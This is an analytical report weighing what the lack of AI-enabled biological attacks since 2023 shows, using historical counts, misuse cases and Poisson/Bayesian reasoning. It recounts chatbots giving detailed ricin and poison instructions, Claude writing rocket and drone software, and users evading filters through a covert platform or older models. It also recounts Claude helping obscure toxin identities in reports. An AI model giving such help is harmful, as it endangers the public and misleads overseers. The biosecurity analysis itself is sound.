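# What the absence of AI-enabled biological attacks shows about the risk

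## The argument from absence and the claims it is aimed at

A biological attack is the deliberate release of a toxin or a pathogen (a disease-causing organism such as a virus or bacterium). Such attacks have been rare. Since 2023, AI developers and some biosecurity researchers have warned that AI could make them easier to carry out, and therefore more frequent or more deadly. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a mass-casualty attack (one killing 100 or more people) in which AI helped the attacker. Sceptics take this as a sign that the warnings were exaggerated. Whether they are right depends on which warning they mean and how many attacks it gave reason to expect by now.

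### The terms of the debate

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. They can gather scattered information, write out a procedure and help a user work out why something went wrong.

Biological design tools are more specialised. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains, they predict the structure of proteins, design new ones or estimate what a mutation will do. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Untrained users will struggle to supply the right inputs or read the results, though researchers expect chatbots to start operating these tools for them. Most of the warnings discussed here concern language models, because those are what an untrained person would use.

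An AI-enabled biological attack is one in which an AI system gave the attacker help that mattered to planning, production or delivery. Merely having access to a chatbot does not count. "Uplift" is the increase in a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task when they add AI to the tools they already have, such as search engines and textbooks. A model gives no uplift if it only repeats what the person could have found just as quickly with a search engine, even if its answer looks alarming.

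Safeguards are the measures developers use to refuse, filter, monitor or restrict dangerous biological requests. They work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model's parameters, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict what they do with them.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the sceptical argument runs as follows:

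1. If AI had made biological attacks much easier, at least one AI-enabled mass-casualty attack would probably have happened by now.
2. Nobody knows of one.
3. So AI has probably not made biological attacks much easier, and the warnings are probably exaggerated.

Few writers state the argument this explicitly. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) come closest in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that if biological weapons were so simple to develop, "more states and terrorist groups would have achieved satisfactory results". Their evidence is the long history of state programmes and terrorist plots, nearly all of it from before chatbots existed. That history supports a view about how hard the weapons are to make, but it can't show what AI has changed since.

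Other sceptics only imply the argument when they remark on how rare bioterrorism is. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, says it is rare because biological weapons are hard to make and work badly as weapons, since an attacker can neither time nor aim a spreading virus. She concludes that AI "doesn't yet significantly change the calculus" for someone who wants to cause harm, partly because it also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier. Al Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks why a disturbed loner would not just buy a rifle, and challenges readers to name one existing terrorist group that has "these lofty goals."

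These writers mostly argue from the rarity of attacks before AI, while the argument above depends on the absence of attacks since. The two are easy to confuse. The rarity of attacks before 2023 sets the baseline. By Olvera's count, the anthrax letters of 2001 are the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to have killed anyone. The absence of attacks since 2023 is supposed to test whether AI has changed that baseline, but the baseline is so low that a few more years without an attack look much the same as the years before them.

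### When absence is evidence

Suppose a friend abroad says she has posted a parcel. If there is no parcel on the recipient's doormat the next morning, that is no evidence about whether she posted it, because it could not have arrived yet. If there is still none after six weeks, the recipient has good reason to doubt that she posted it, provided that parcels from her country normally get through and the courier doesn't leave them with a neighbour.

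The absence of attacks counts against a claim only to the extent that, if the claim were true, an attack should have happened by now and somebody would have noticed it. The absence must also be less surprising if the claim is false. Someone who thinks AI has changed nothing expects no known attacks, so the absence of attacks supports that view only over the view that there should have been some by now.

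So the argument depends mostly on premise 1. That premise is qualified with "probably", and how probable depends on what a given warning predicted. Many of the warnings predicted very little that anyone could check by 2026.

### Three claims that absence bears on differently

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged policymakers to work towards more precise threat models, with tests that have clear controls. A first step in that direction is to separate three claims that often travel under the single heading of "AI biorisk":

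- **Capability:** AI models can help a person with the work of a biological attack.
- **Opportunity:** because of AI, more people could now carry one out.
- **Occurrence:** attacks will happen at some rate, or by some date.

Each claim requires more to be true than the one before it. A model can help experts without giving more people the ability to attack, and more people can gain that ability without anyone who has it wanting to use it.

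**Capability.** Brent and McKelvey (2025) make this claim most plainly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which concludes that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". They held dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. OpenAI made a capability claim about the near future. Fortune (2025) reported that the company worried its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift", meaning that they would let people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons.

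The absence of attacks is little evidence against claims that models can help, because a model may be able to help even if nobody with bad intentions has asked. Direct tests are much better evidence, but their results so far are mixed. Transformer describes a troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. It also describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either a mid-2025 language model or the internet without AI. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. The trial is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. It is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with AI at the end of 2026.

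The most developed case against the capability claim does not rely on the absence of attacks. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have claimed since the 1980s that each new biological technology would let unskilled people make weapons. She thinks they overrate written instructions and underrate tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working alongside others and often can't put into words. Her example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had detailed protocols and samples, but still needed five years and a visiting team from the institute that had designed the weapon. Brent and McKelvey dispute this point. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and they argue that language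 models can put much of the necessary know-how into words. Neither example closely matches a lone attacker making a biological weapon with a language model's help, since the Norwegian was making an explosive rather than growing a living organism, and Stepnogorsk was an established Soviet plant. More bench trials could settle this disagreement in a way that more years without an attack could not.

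Some of the claims are about opportunity. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism*, Hiebert quotes Brent, McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, as writing that "those barriers are falling apart", referring to obstacles that some would-be attackers still face, such as access to laboratories. Bill Gates has also warned that AI could serve as a bioterrorism weapon in the wrong hands (Pringle 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*), but he describes what could happen without estimating how often.

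Mauroni is the clearest opponent of this claim. He takes five general requirements for a biological weapon from a 2005 study by Milton Leitenberg and grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the middle three. But he thinks the first and last, obtaining the right strain and dispersing the product, remain big obstacles, and he complains that the warnings tend to skip them.

The absence of attacks bears on the opportunity claim only when combined with an estimate of how many people want to attack. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks have stayed extremely rare. For sceptics, this suggests that lack of skill was never the main thing holding attackers back, so giving more people the skill will change little. But it also means that the number of capable people can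 grow without leading to more attacks, so the absence of attacks does not prove that the number has not grown. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, too few to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

Claims about occurrence are the ones that an absence of attacks can weaken, and the more definite the claim, the more absence can weaken it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is unusual in giving figures. It estimates that the capabilities of future AI systems might raise the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would be a grave increase, since an epidemic can kill on a very large scale. Yet even at 1.0% a year, about ninety-nine years in a hundred would pass without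 such an epidemic, so a few quiet years are little evidence against the estimate. Brent and McKelvey also make a claim about occurrence when they write of an "increased probability" that biological weapons will be used, but they attach no number to it.

Sceptics also make claims about whether attacks will occur. Lentzos and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that AI in its existing form was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. The lack of a mass-casualty attack since then fits their forecast, but it fits GovAI's figures almost equally well.

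### How Amodei answers the sceptics

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, makes all three claims in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the best-known recent warning. Fortune (2026) covered the long essay on its release in January 2026. On capability, he says that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models perhaps "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. On opportunity, he says that without safeguards, models are probably nearing the point where they could take someone with a science or engineering degree, though not one in biology, through the whole process. On occurrence, he fears that among the many malicious people who would gain this power, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

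The first of these figures could still leave the chance of success very small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untrained attacker had one chance in a thousand of succeeding. Tripling that would give three in a thousand, and a dozen attempts would still most likely all fail. Amodei's capability claim could therefore be entirely correct even if no attack has succeeded.

He answers the 2023 objection that everything was already on Google by saying that key steps and much practical know-how never were. He cites his own company's mid-2025 measurements against the later objection that models gave only theoretical information and no help through the whole process. He supports screening orders for synthetic DNA, but as a complement to safeguards on AI models, and he points out that US federal law does not require it.

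Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen raised, is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. The work takes months and might infect the attacker, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei concedes all this but calls it "very flimsy protection to rely on". He says that motives change, and that ideologically driven terrorists have shown the patience that loners lack. To the point about PhDs who could attack but don't, he replies that people with the skill to release a plague tend to have careers and a lot to lose, so few people have had both the ability and the motive. AI would give the ability to people who already have the motive, and the restraint of trained biologists is weak evidence of how those people would behave.

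That is a reasonable answer to the objection about motive, but it rests on a prediction about people who have not yet had the chance to act. The absence of attacks should eventually help test that prediction. Amodei does not expect attacks the moment they become widely possible ("I would bet against that"), but he sees a serious risk of a major attack "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". He gives no probability and no starting date. Unlike a claim that an attack will come "sooner or later", a claim about "a few years" can be undermined by enough years without one, but less than one year has passed since he wrote it.

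### Four replies to the argument

People who take the warnings seriously have four replies to the argument from absence:

- **Preparation time:** an attacker who began with AI's help may not have had time to finish.
- **Few attackers:** so few people want to commit such an attack that none would be expected yet, even if AI had made it much easier.
- **Prevention:** the warnings led to safeguards and other measures, and those stopped attacks that would otherwise have happened.
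- **Missed attempts:** people may have tried and failed, or carried out attacks that nobody recognised as deliberate or as AI-enabled, so the public record is incomplete.

Anyone who uses one of these replies takes on a further commitment. The few-attackers reply uses an argument that sceptics themselves make. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it", and answered that most people don't want to do it. If that explains the absence of attacks, the absence doesn't count against the capability claim, but anyone predicting frequent attacks has to lower the prediction. The prevention reply needs evidence that particular measures stopped or deterred particular people, because otherwise it could explain away any length of absence.

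## Establish what has and has not happened

The sceptical argument's second premise, that nobody knows of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack, concerns only the last stage of a long process. An attacker has to become interested in biological weapons, obtain a pathogen or toxin, release it, and kill a hundred people with it. Many people got part of the way before AI could help them, and some now ask chatbots their questions, but a record of only completed mass killings would omit all of them.

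### A century of cases before chatbots

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, searched public sources for every allegation that someone had used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in a biological agent during the twentieth century. The 2001 revision runs to the end of 2000. Carus looked into 269 allegations and could confirm 180 cases involving terrorists, criminals or unidentified people:

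| How far they got | Terrorists | Criminals | Unclear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Acquired and used it, or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Three quarters of the cases were only threats or hoaxes. At least 113 of them involved anthrax, but someone possessed it in any form in only three. People who obtained an agent were much more likely to go through with an attack, and 21 of the 33 who did so used it or tried to. An arrest for possession is therefore a far stronger warning sign than a threatening letter, and any count that combines the two will exaggerate the number of serious attackers.

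The cases of use produced 881 victims, ten of whom died. Of the victims, 751 came from one attack in 1984, when the Rajneeshees, a religious group, contaminated salad bars in Oregon without killing anyone. Criminals caused all ten deaths, and none of them killed more than three people. Carus found two groups that clearly wanted to kill on a large scale: R.I.S.E., whose founders hoped to wipe out most of humanity and start again, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Neither is known to have made anyone ill with a biological agent.

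Only one claim in the catalogue would pass the threshold of 100 deaths. A Polish official said that resistance fighters had killed 200 Germans with biological agents early in the Second World War, but nobody ever confirmed it.

Carus also found that everyone who made a victim ill had at least basic scientific or medical training. If that held for a hundred years, an attack by someone with no such training would be a better sign of uplift from AI than another attack by a doctor or a microbiologist. Carus thought that difficulty obtaining an agent had rarely stopped anyone, but that everyone who tried to spread one through the air had failed. This supports Mauroni's view that dispersal is a big obstacle, but not his view that acquisition is one too. They disagree less about acquisition than it seems, because Mauroni was writing about getting the right strain for a weapon, and many of the perpetrators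 Carus studied settled for agents with little military value.

The catalogue also shows how much a count depends on the person counting. Of the 180 cases, 153 date from the 1990s. Carus took this as a sign of growing interest, but most of the 153 were threats by unidentified people, nearly all of them anthrax hoaxes. Carus had at first placed only three of 12 terrorist cases in the 1990s, but the trend changed after more research, which put 19 of 27 in that decade.

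### Counts that reach the present century

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) covers the years after 2000. It analyses a University of Maryland database of events between 1990 and 2020 and counts 123 involving biological agents, or about four a year, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. Chemical agents were involved in 434 events and killed 965 people. The database includes plans and threats as well as attacks, and it leaves out crimes with no ideological motive, so adding its total to Carus's would be a mistake.

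*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives lower figures from a 2015 risk assessment: 42 bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, and 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015. That is about one of each per year, and these counts also include hoaxes and threats. Other estimates range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Much of this tenfold difference probably comes from disagreement about what counts as an incident.

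The sources also differ on deaths. Like Olvera, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports only one bioterrorist attack in recent decades that killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001, which caused five deaths. Tin and colleagues count 19 deaths since 1990. Part of the difference may be double counting, since they entered an event under every type of agent it involved, and their deaths by type add up to 984, while their overall total is 980. Part may also come from toxins, which some experts treat as chemical weapons. Ricin alone was the agent in 51 of the 123 events.

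Nobody needs to settle these disputes to see that mass-casualty attacks are missing from all three counts. The 123 events in the Maryland database killed 19 people between them, so no single one can have killed 100. The database omits ordinary crimes, but the 24 biological crimes in the 2015 assessment killed only one person. Together with Carus's catalogue, these figures point to no confirmed mass-casualty biological attack by a non-state actor between 1900 and 2020. (The same is not true of states. Tin and colleagues put the deaths from biological warfare over the past hundred years in the thousands, and give the example of the Japanese army, which poisoned more than 1,000 wells in Chinese villages during the Second World War.)

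That leaves two quite different baselines:

- **All incidents:** somewhere between one every few years and several a year, most of which hurt nobody.
- **Mass-casualty attacks by non-state actors:** none confirmed in 120 years.

The baseline for mass-casualty attacks is zero, so a few more years without one reveal little. Smaller incidents happen often enough that a change would show up sooner. But the Maryland data stop in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and information about AI since then comes mainly from companies and journalists, who were not trying to compile a complete list.

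Confident forecasts of a biological attack also predate chatbots. Carus cites a press report that Clinton administration officials told a closed Senate hearing in April 1998 that there was a "high degree of likelihood" of an attack within ten years. The anthrax letters followed three years later. The forecast was right if the officials meant a biological attack of any size and wrong if they meant one with mass casualties, but the reported wording does not make clear which they meant.

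### AI in other weapons programmes

The lack of AI-enabled biological attacks is unlikely to be because people who build weapons have been slow to take up AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

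The Yemeni case went furthest towards a working weapon. A cell in the north of the country used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that Anthropic does not name the group, but that the context makes clear it means the Iran-backed Houthi militia. Safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the users asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

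In Russia, a group that Anthropic believes to be a small team of freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the drones to choose their own targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards. They claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify.

At least some armed groups and weapons developers already use language models for engineering work. This is evidence that they are willing to use AI to develop weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can enable a novice to make one. According to Anthropic, the people developing these weapons already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware. They wanted software, which a language model can write and a user can test on a computer the same day. An untrained person who wanted a biological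 weapon would start without the materials or the expertise, and would have no comparably quick way to test the model's advice.

The choice of weapons also fits Olvera and Mauroni's argument that people who want to commit violence have easier options than biological weapons. But Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show how often violent groups choose rockets over pathogens.

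### Questions to chatbots about poisons and pathogens

The main public evidence that ordinary users have asked chatbots about biological weapons is a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which drew on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. Its central finding, as reported in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), is that hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries were about poisons. Pearl thinks the Journal strongly implied that these were real users rather than people the company had asked to test the model.

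Antena 3's *WSJ*, a longer Romanian account, reports that specialists in biology and counterterrorism later read the conversations and found some of the replies lethally accurate. It says OpenAI employees thought some of the instructions were simple enough for a keen school biology student to follow. Some users asked about spreading pathogens through the air, and one wanted to make measles resistant to the vaccine.

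One user most resembles a would-be attacker. This person asked how to make ricin, received detailed instructions, and then said they wanted to kill their parents. Ricin is a toxin, so releasing it deliberately would count as a biological attack, and the chatbot's instructions could make the attack AI-enabled. But the intended victims were two people, and stating an intention is far short of possessing the toxin. In Carus's catalogue, the case would fall under threats or expressions of interest.

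OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and US federal law did not require it to. Suspending an account does not trigger an investigation into what the user did next. The reports of the investigation therefore show that people asked, but not whether any of them went on to try.

How much interest do "hundreds" of users represent? There are several reasons not to read too much into the number:

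- Most of the questions were about poisons, and poisoners usually want to kill one or two people.
- Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, another Romanian account, reports that the Journal could not tell whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbot's limits. It adds that people put similar questions to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.
- Carus confirmed only ten cases of mere interest in a whole century, but nobody was keeping a log of what people looked up in libraries. Chatbots record idle curiosity that used to leave no trace.
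- Industry employees told the Journal that more and more users ask how to kill large numbers of people. The number of people using chatbots has grown as well, so a rising count doesn't by itself show that a larger share of them are dangerous.

The number may be too low because it covers only the users somebody noticed. OpenAI can't see what people ask an open-weight model on their own computers.

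The accounts also differ on dates. Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025, while Realitatea says the conversations the Journal examined took place in early 2026. The dates matter for working out which model gave the answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release.

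The specialists judged whether the replies were correct, which doesn't show whether they gave any uplift. According to Pearl's article, reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now.

Journalists and researchers have run many tests that are easy to mistake for incidents. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen capable of mass killing. ChatGPT gave accurate instructions. Esvelt put the unassembled components in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has summarised press reports of chatbots producing long protocols for dangerous viruses. Experts found technical errors in the protocols, and developers replied that many of the tests had used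 older models.

Such tests are evidence about capability, but they don't count as attempts because the people asking had no intention of hurting anyone. In Esvelt's case, the user was also an expert who could recognise a good answer.

### Scientists who used Claude for risky research

The most detailed evidence about biology comes from the same Anthropic report. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that its own platform may have been misused for biological weapons. If so, the lack of company reports before September 2026 is not evidence that companies had nothing to report.

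Anthropic describes five cases, all involving working scientists, and does not assert that any of them intended harm. It calls the research dual-use, meaning the same results could be used for medicine or weapons.

**Chikungunya.** In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its services use AI models covertly. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. Claude later gave editorial help with materials from the same research. The operator used more permissive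 models for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic saw only part of what these users were doing.

A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plan was at an early stage, though Anthropic thought the research group probably had physical access to virus samples. The safeguards on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two older, weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with clerical parts of data analysis and study design.

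A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox. The draft took about an hour and covered everything from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. Opus 5 is far more capable than the models in the bird flu case. The filter did not intervene because the application's stated aim was to weaken the virus.

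**Venoms and toxins.** The remaining two cases involved substances that cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, with painkillers among the stated goals. Another redesigned toxins under a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filter largely did not interfere with either researcher's work. Anthropic says this was intended, because the filter is meant to stop novices from making known weapons and cannot reliably determine an expert's intentions.

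According to the New York Times headline, Anthropic blocked "possible efforts to build biological weapons." This overstates the evidence, because Anthropic did not establish that anyone was building a weapon, and its filter let through much of the work in the last three cases before the company banned the accounts.

In the wider search behind the report, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The company did not publish how many fell into each group.

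Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic reasonably withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, because identifying people who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them. It is also arguing for a policy under which companies would offer their most advanced biological help only to users they have vetted. Still, its account is fairly restrained. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude, and it calls the bird flu researcher's gain from the model limited, which a company trying to raise the alarm might have left out.

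These cases concern trained people with laboratories and, in several instances, state support, whereas most of the warnings are about an untrained person with a grudge or a cause. Even if one of the projects did belong to a weapons programme, there might be no attack to observe, because a state can develop a weapon and keep it in reserve. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought their research was basic or defensive. The absence of attacks is therefore almost worthless as evidence about this kind of misuse.

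### What the record supports

The public record supports premise 2 as worded, but not the broader claim that nobody has been interested. Hundreds of people have asked, at least one while talking about murder. Scientists with access to dangerous viruses have also gone to some trouble to use American models that were not available to them.

The evidence about attempts is thinner. The published accounts of the cases below do not establish that anyone used AI to obtain or release an agent for an attack. But the companies saw only users' conversations, not any laboratory work, and in the ChatGPT cases OpenAI did not alert anyone who could have looked further. We can therefore report that there has been no known mass-casualty attack, but we would be guessing if we said there had been no attempts.

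The table sets out the main AI-related cases that came to light between 2023 and September 2026, including two that involved no biology.

| Date | Actor | What they sought | AI's role | Outcome | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kevin Esvelt, biologist | A demonstration for officials | ChatGPT gave accurate instructions for assembling a pathogen | Unassembled components shown at a White House meeting | Fair: press account in The Star; a test by an expert, with no attacker |
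| From summer 2025 (accounts differ) | Hundreds of ChatGPT users | Mostly poisons, some biological weapons | Step-by-step answers to some users | Accounts suspended, authorities not told | Moderate on the questions, poor on intent: retellings of one investigation by Pearl, Antena 3 and Realitatea |
| Same investigation | One ChatGPT user | Ricin; spoke of killing their parents | Detailed instructions | Account suspended; no attack reported | Weak: unnamed sources, one conversation |
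| Disrupted by August 2026 | Cell in northern Yemen | Guided rockets and missiles | Claude wrote guidance software | Rocket test, apparently a failure | Moderate: Anthropic's own investigation |
| From May 2026 | Russia-based freelancers | Autonomous attack drones | Claude wrote and tested software | Simulation and tests on real hardware | Moderate: Anthropic; funding claims unverified |
| From May 2026 | Virologists using a covert platform | Research on altering chikungunya | Grant request blocked; later editorial help | Accounts banned; operator back within days | Moderate on use, none on harmful intent: Anthropic, names withheld |
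| Found in May 2026 | Researcher outside the US | Research on bird flu in mammals | Planning and data analysis on two older models | Early-stage research plan; account banned | As above |
| By August 2026 | Customer of a reseller | Grant for orthopoxvirus research | Opus 5 drafted the whole application | Application written; account banned | As above |
| Banned in May 2026 | Two researchers with state support | New venom and toxin molecules, with medical aims | Help with computational design; progress reports in one case | Work largely unimpeded until the bans | As above |

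## Calculate what zero attacks implies before any correction

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument is that if AI had made attacks "much easier", one would probably have happened by now. We can calculate how probable an attack would have been once someone specifies how many attacks a year "much easier" means.

The simplest calculation assumes that AI has been equally useful to attackers since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, that an attacker can act on its help at once, and that the public hears of every attack. These assumptions favour sceptics of the risk, because they make the lack of attacks look like stronger evidence of low risk than it is. A fairer calculation would count only the effective exposure, the part of that period in which an attacker who began with AI's help could already have finished.

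### The chance of a quiet period

The attack rate, λ (lambda), is the expected number of attacks per year. A rate of 0.5 means one attack every two years on average, though the gaps between attacks would vary widely.

Suppose the rate is 0.5 and attacks happen independently of each other. The chance of an attack in any one month is then about 0.5/12, or 4.2%, which leaves a 95.8% chance of a quiet month. The chance of twelve quiet months in a row is 0.958 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 60%. Cutting the year into days or hours instead of months makes the answer settle at 60.7%, which is e^(−0.5), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For any rate λ and any number of years T, the formula is:

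**Chance of no attack in T years = e^(−λT)**

The chance of seeing no attacks depends only on λT, the attack rate multiplied by the length of the period. One year without an attack at a rate of one a year is as likely as ten years without one at a rate of one a decade. In both cases λT is 1, and the chance of seeing no attacks is 37%. A quiet period as long as the average gap between attacks is therefore not very surprising, though people tend to think an attack is "overdue" by then.

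The formula also assumes that one attack does not make the next more likely. If attackers copy each other, attacks will come in clusters with longer gaps between them, and a quiet period will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### How high could the rate be?

Surgeons have a similar problem when they try a new operation on a few dozen patients and nobody dies. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises them to estimate how high the risk could still be, rather than conclude that the operation is safe. It recommends the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can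 therefore rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a risk of 1% or 2%.

The rule follows from the formula above. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing no attacks has dropped to 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, or roughly 3, so the upper limit is about 3/T. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 patients. Counting time in days meets that condition, because 3.7 years without an attack is about 1,350 days.

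GPT-4's release was 3.7 years before early December 2026, and 3 divided by 3.7 is about 0.8. On its own, the absence of attacks therefore rules out little below 0.8 mass-casualty attacks a year, or roughly four every five years. A world with one such attack every two years would be far more dangerous than any in recorded history, but it would still be consistent with seeing no attacks over this period.

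The rule means that if the true rate were above 0.8 attacks per year, the chance of seeing none in 3.7 years would be less than 5%. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.8. Calculating the probability of a rate also requires a judgment of how plausible that rate was beforehand, which the rule does not include.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes the rule on these grounds. It recommends using everything already known about the risk, and warns that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision ("It is better to be candid than conservative"). Claiming to know nothing doesn't solve the problem, because there is more than one way to express ignorance in numbers. After 3.7 years without an attack, two standard ways give expected rates of 0.27 and 0.14 attacks a year, both far too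 high given the historical record.

### Weighing one claim against another

A better method is to compare two definite claims. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is under one claim divided by how probable it is under the other. For two attack rates, λ₁ and λ₀, and no attacks in T years, it is:

**Likelihood ratio = e^(−λ₁T) / e^(−λ₀T) = e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)T)**

If the ratio is 1, the absence of attacks doesn't favor either claim. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the absence is as evidence against the higher rate.

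Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes one multiplication:

**Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

Someone who thinks two claims are equally likely has odds of 1 to 1. If the likelihood ratio is 0.25, the odds become 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 20%. People who start with different odds will end with different odds, but they should all multiply by the same ratio, which separates the effect of the evidence from what each person already believed.

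The philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihood ratios to examine the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. One of his examples is the fossil record. If two species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, creatures intermediate between them must once have lived. If the species have separate ancestors, such intermediates may or may not have existed. Finding an intermediate fossil would therefore support common ancestry, so failing to find one must count against it, at least a little, which means the slogan is wrong if taken literally.

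How much the failure to find a fossil counts against common ancestry depends on how likely palaeontologists were to find one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intermediate creature certainly existed under common ancestry and had an even chance of existing under separate ancestry. If palaeontologists had a 1% chance of finding its fossil if it existed, the chance of finding nothing is 99% under common ancestry and 99.5% under separate ancestry. The likelihood ratio is 0.995, so finding nothing is almost no evidence against common ancestry. If they had a 90% chance of finding the fossil, the figures would be 10% and 55%, and the ratio would be 0.18. The slogan, a decent rule of thumb when the chance of discovery is 1%, is bad advice when it is 90%.

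Sober adds that people who fail to see one thing usually see something else, and that they should base the calculation on the most specific description of what they saw. "No mass-casualty attack" is a fairly vague description of the years since 2023. In those years, people also asked ChatGPT hundreds of questions about poisons and biological weapons, and there was no publicly confirmed release with AI's help. The formula for zero attacks uses only the vague description, so it leaves out some of the evidence.

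### The rates that forecasters have given

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* has the fullest set of published rates. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had gained some new ability by early 2026. If a model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median rose to 1.5%.

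These numbers need some care before they go into the formula:

- The threshold is 100,000 deaths, a thousand times the threshold for a mass-casualty attack.
- In a follow-up survey by the institute, "human-caused" covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. If the first survey used the word in the same way, the rates for attacks alone would be lower.
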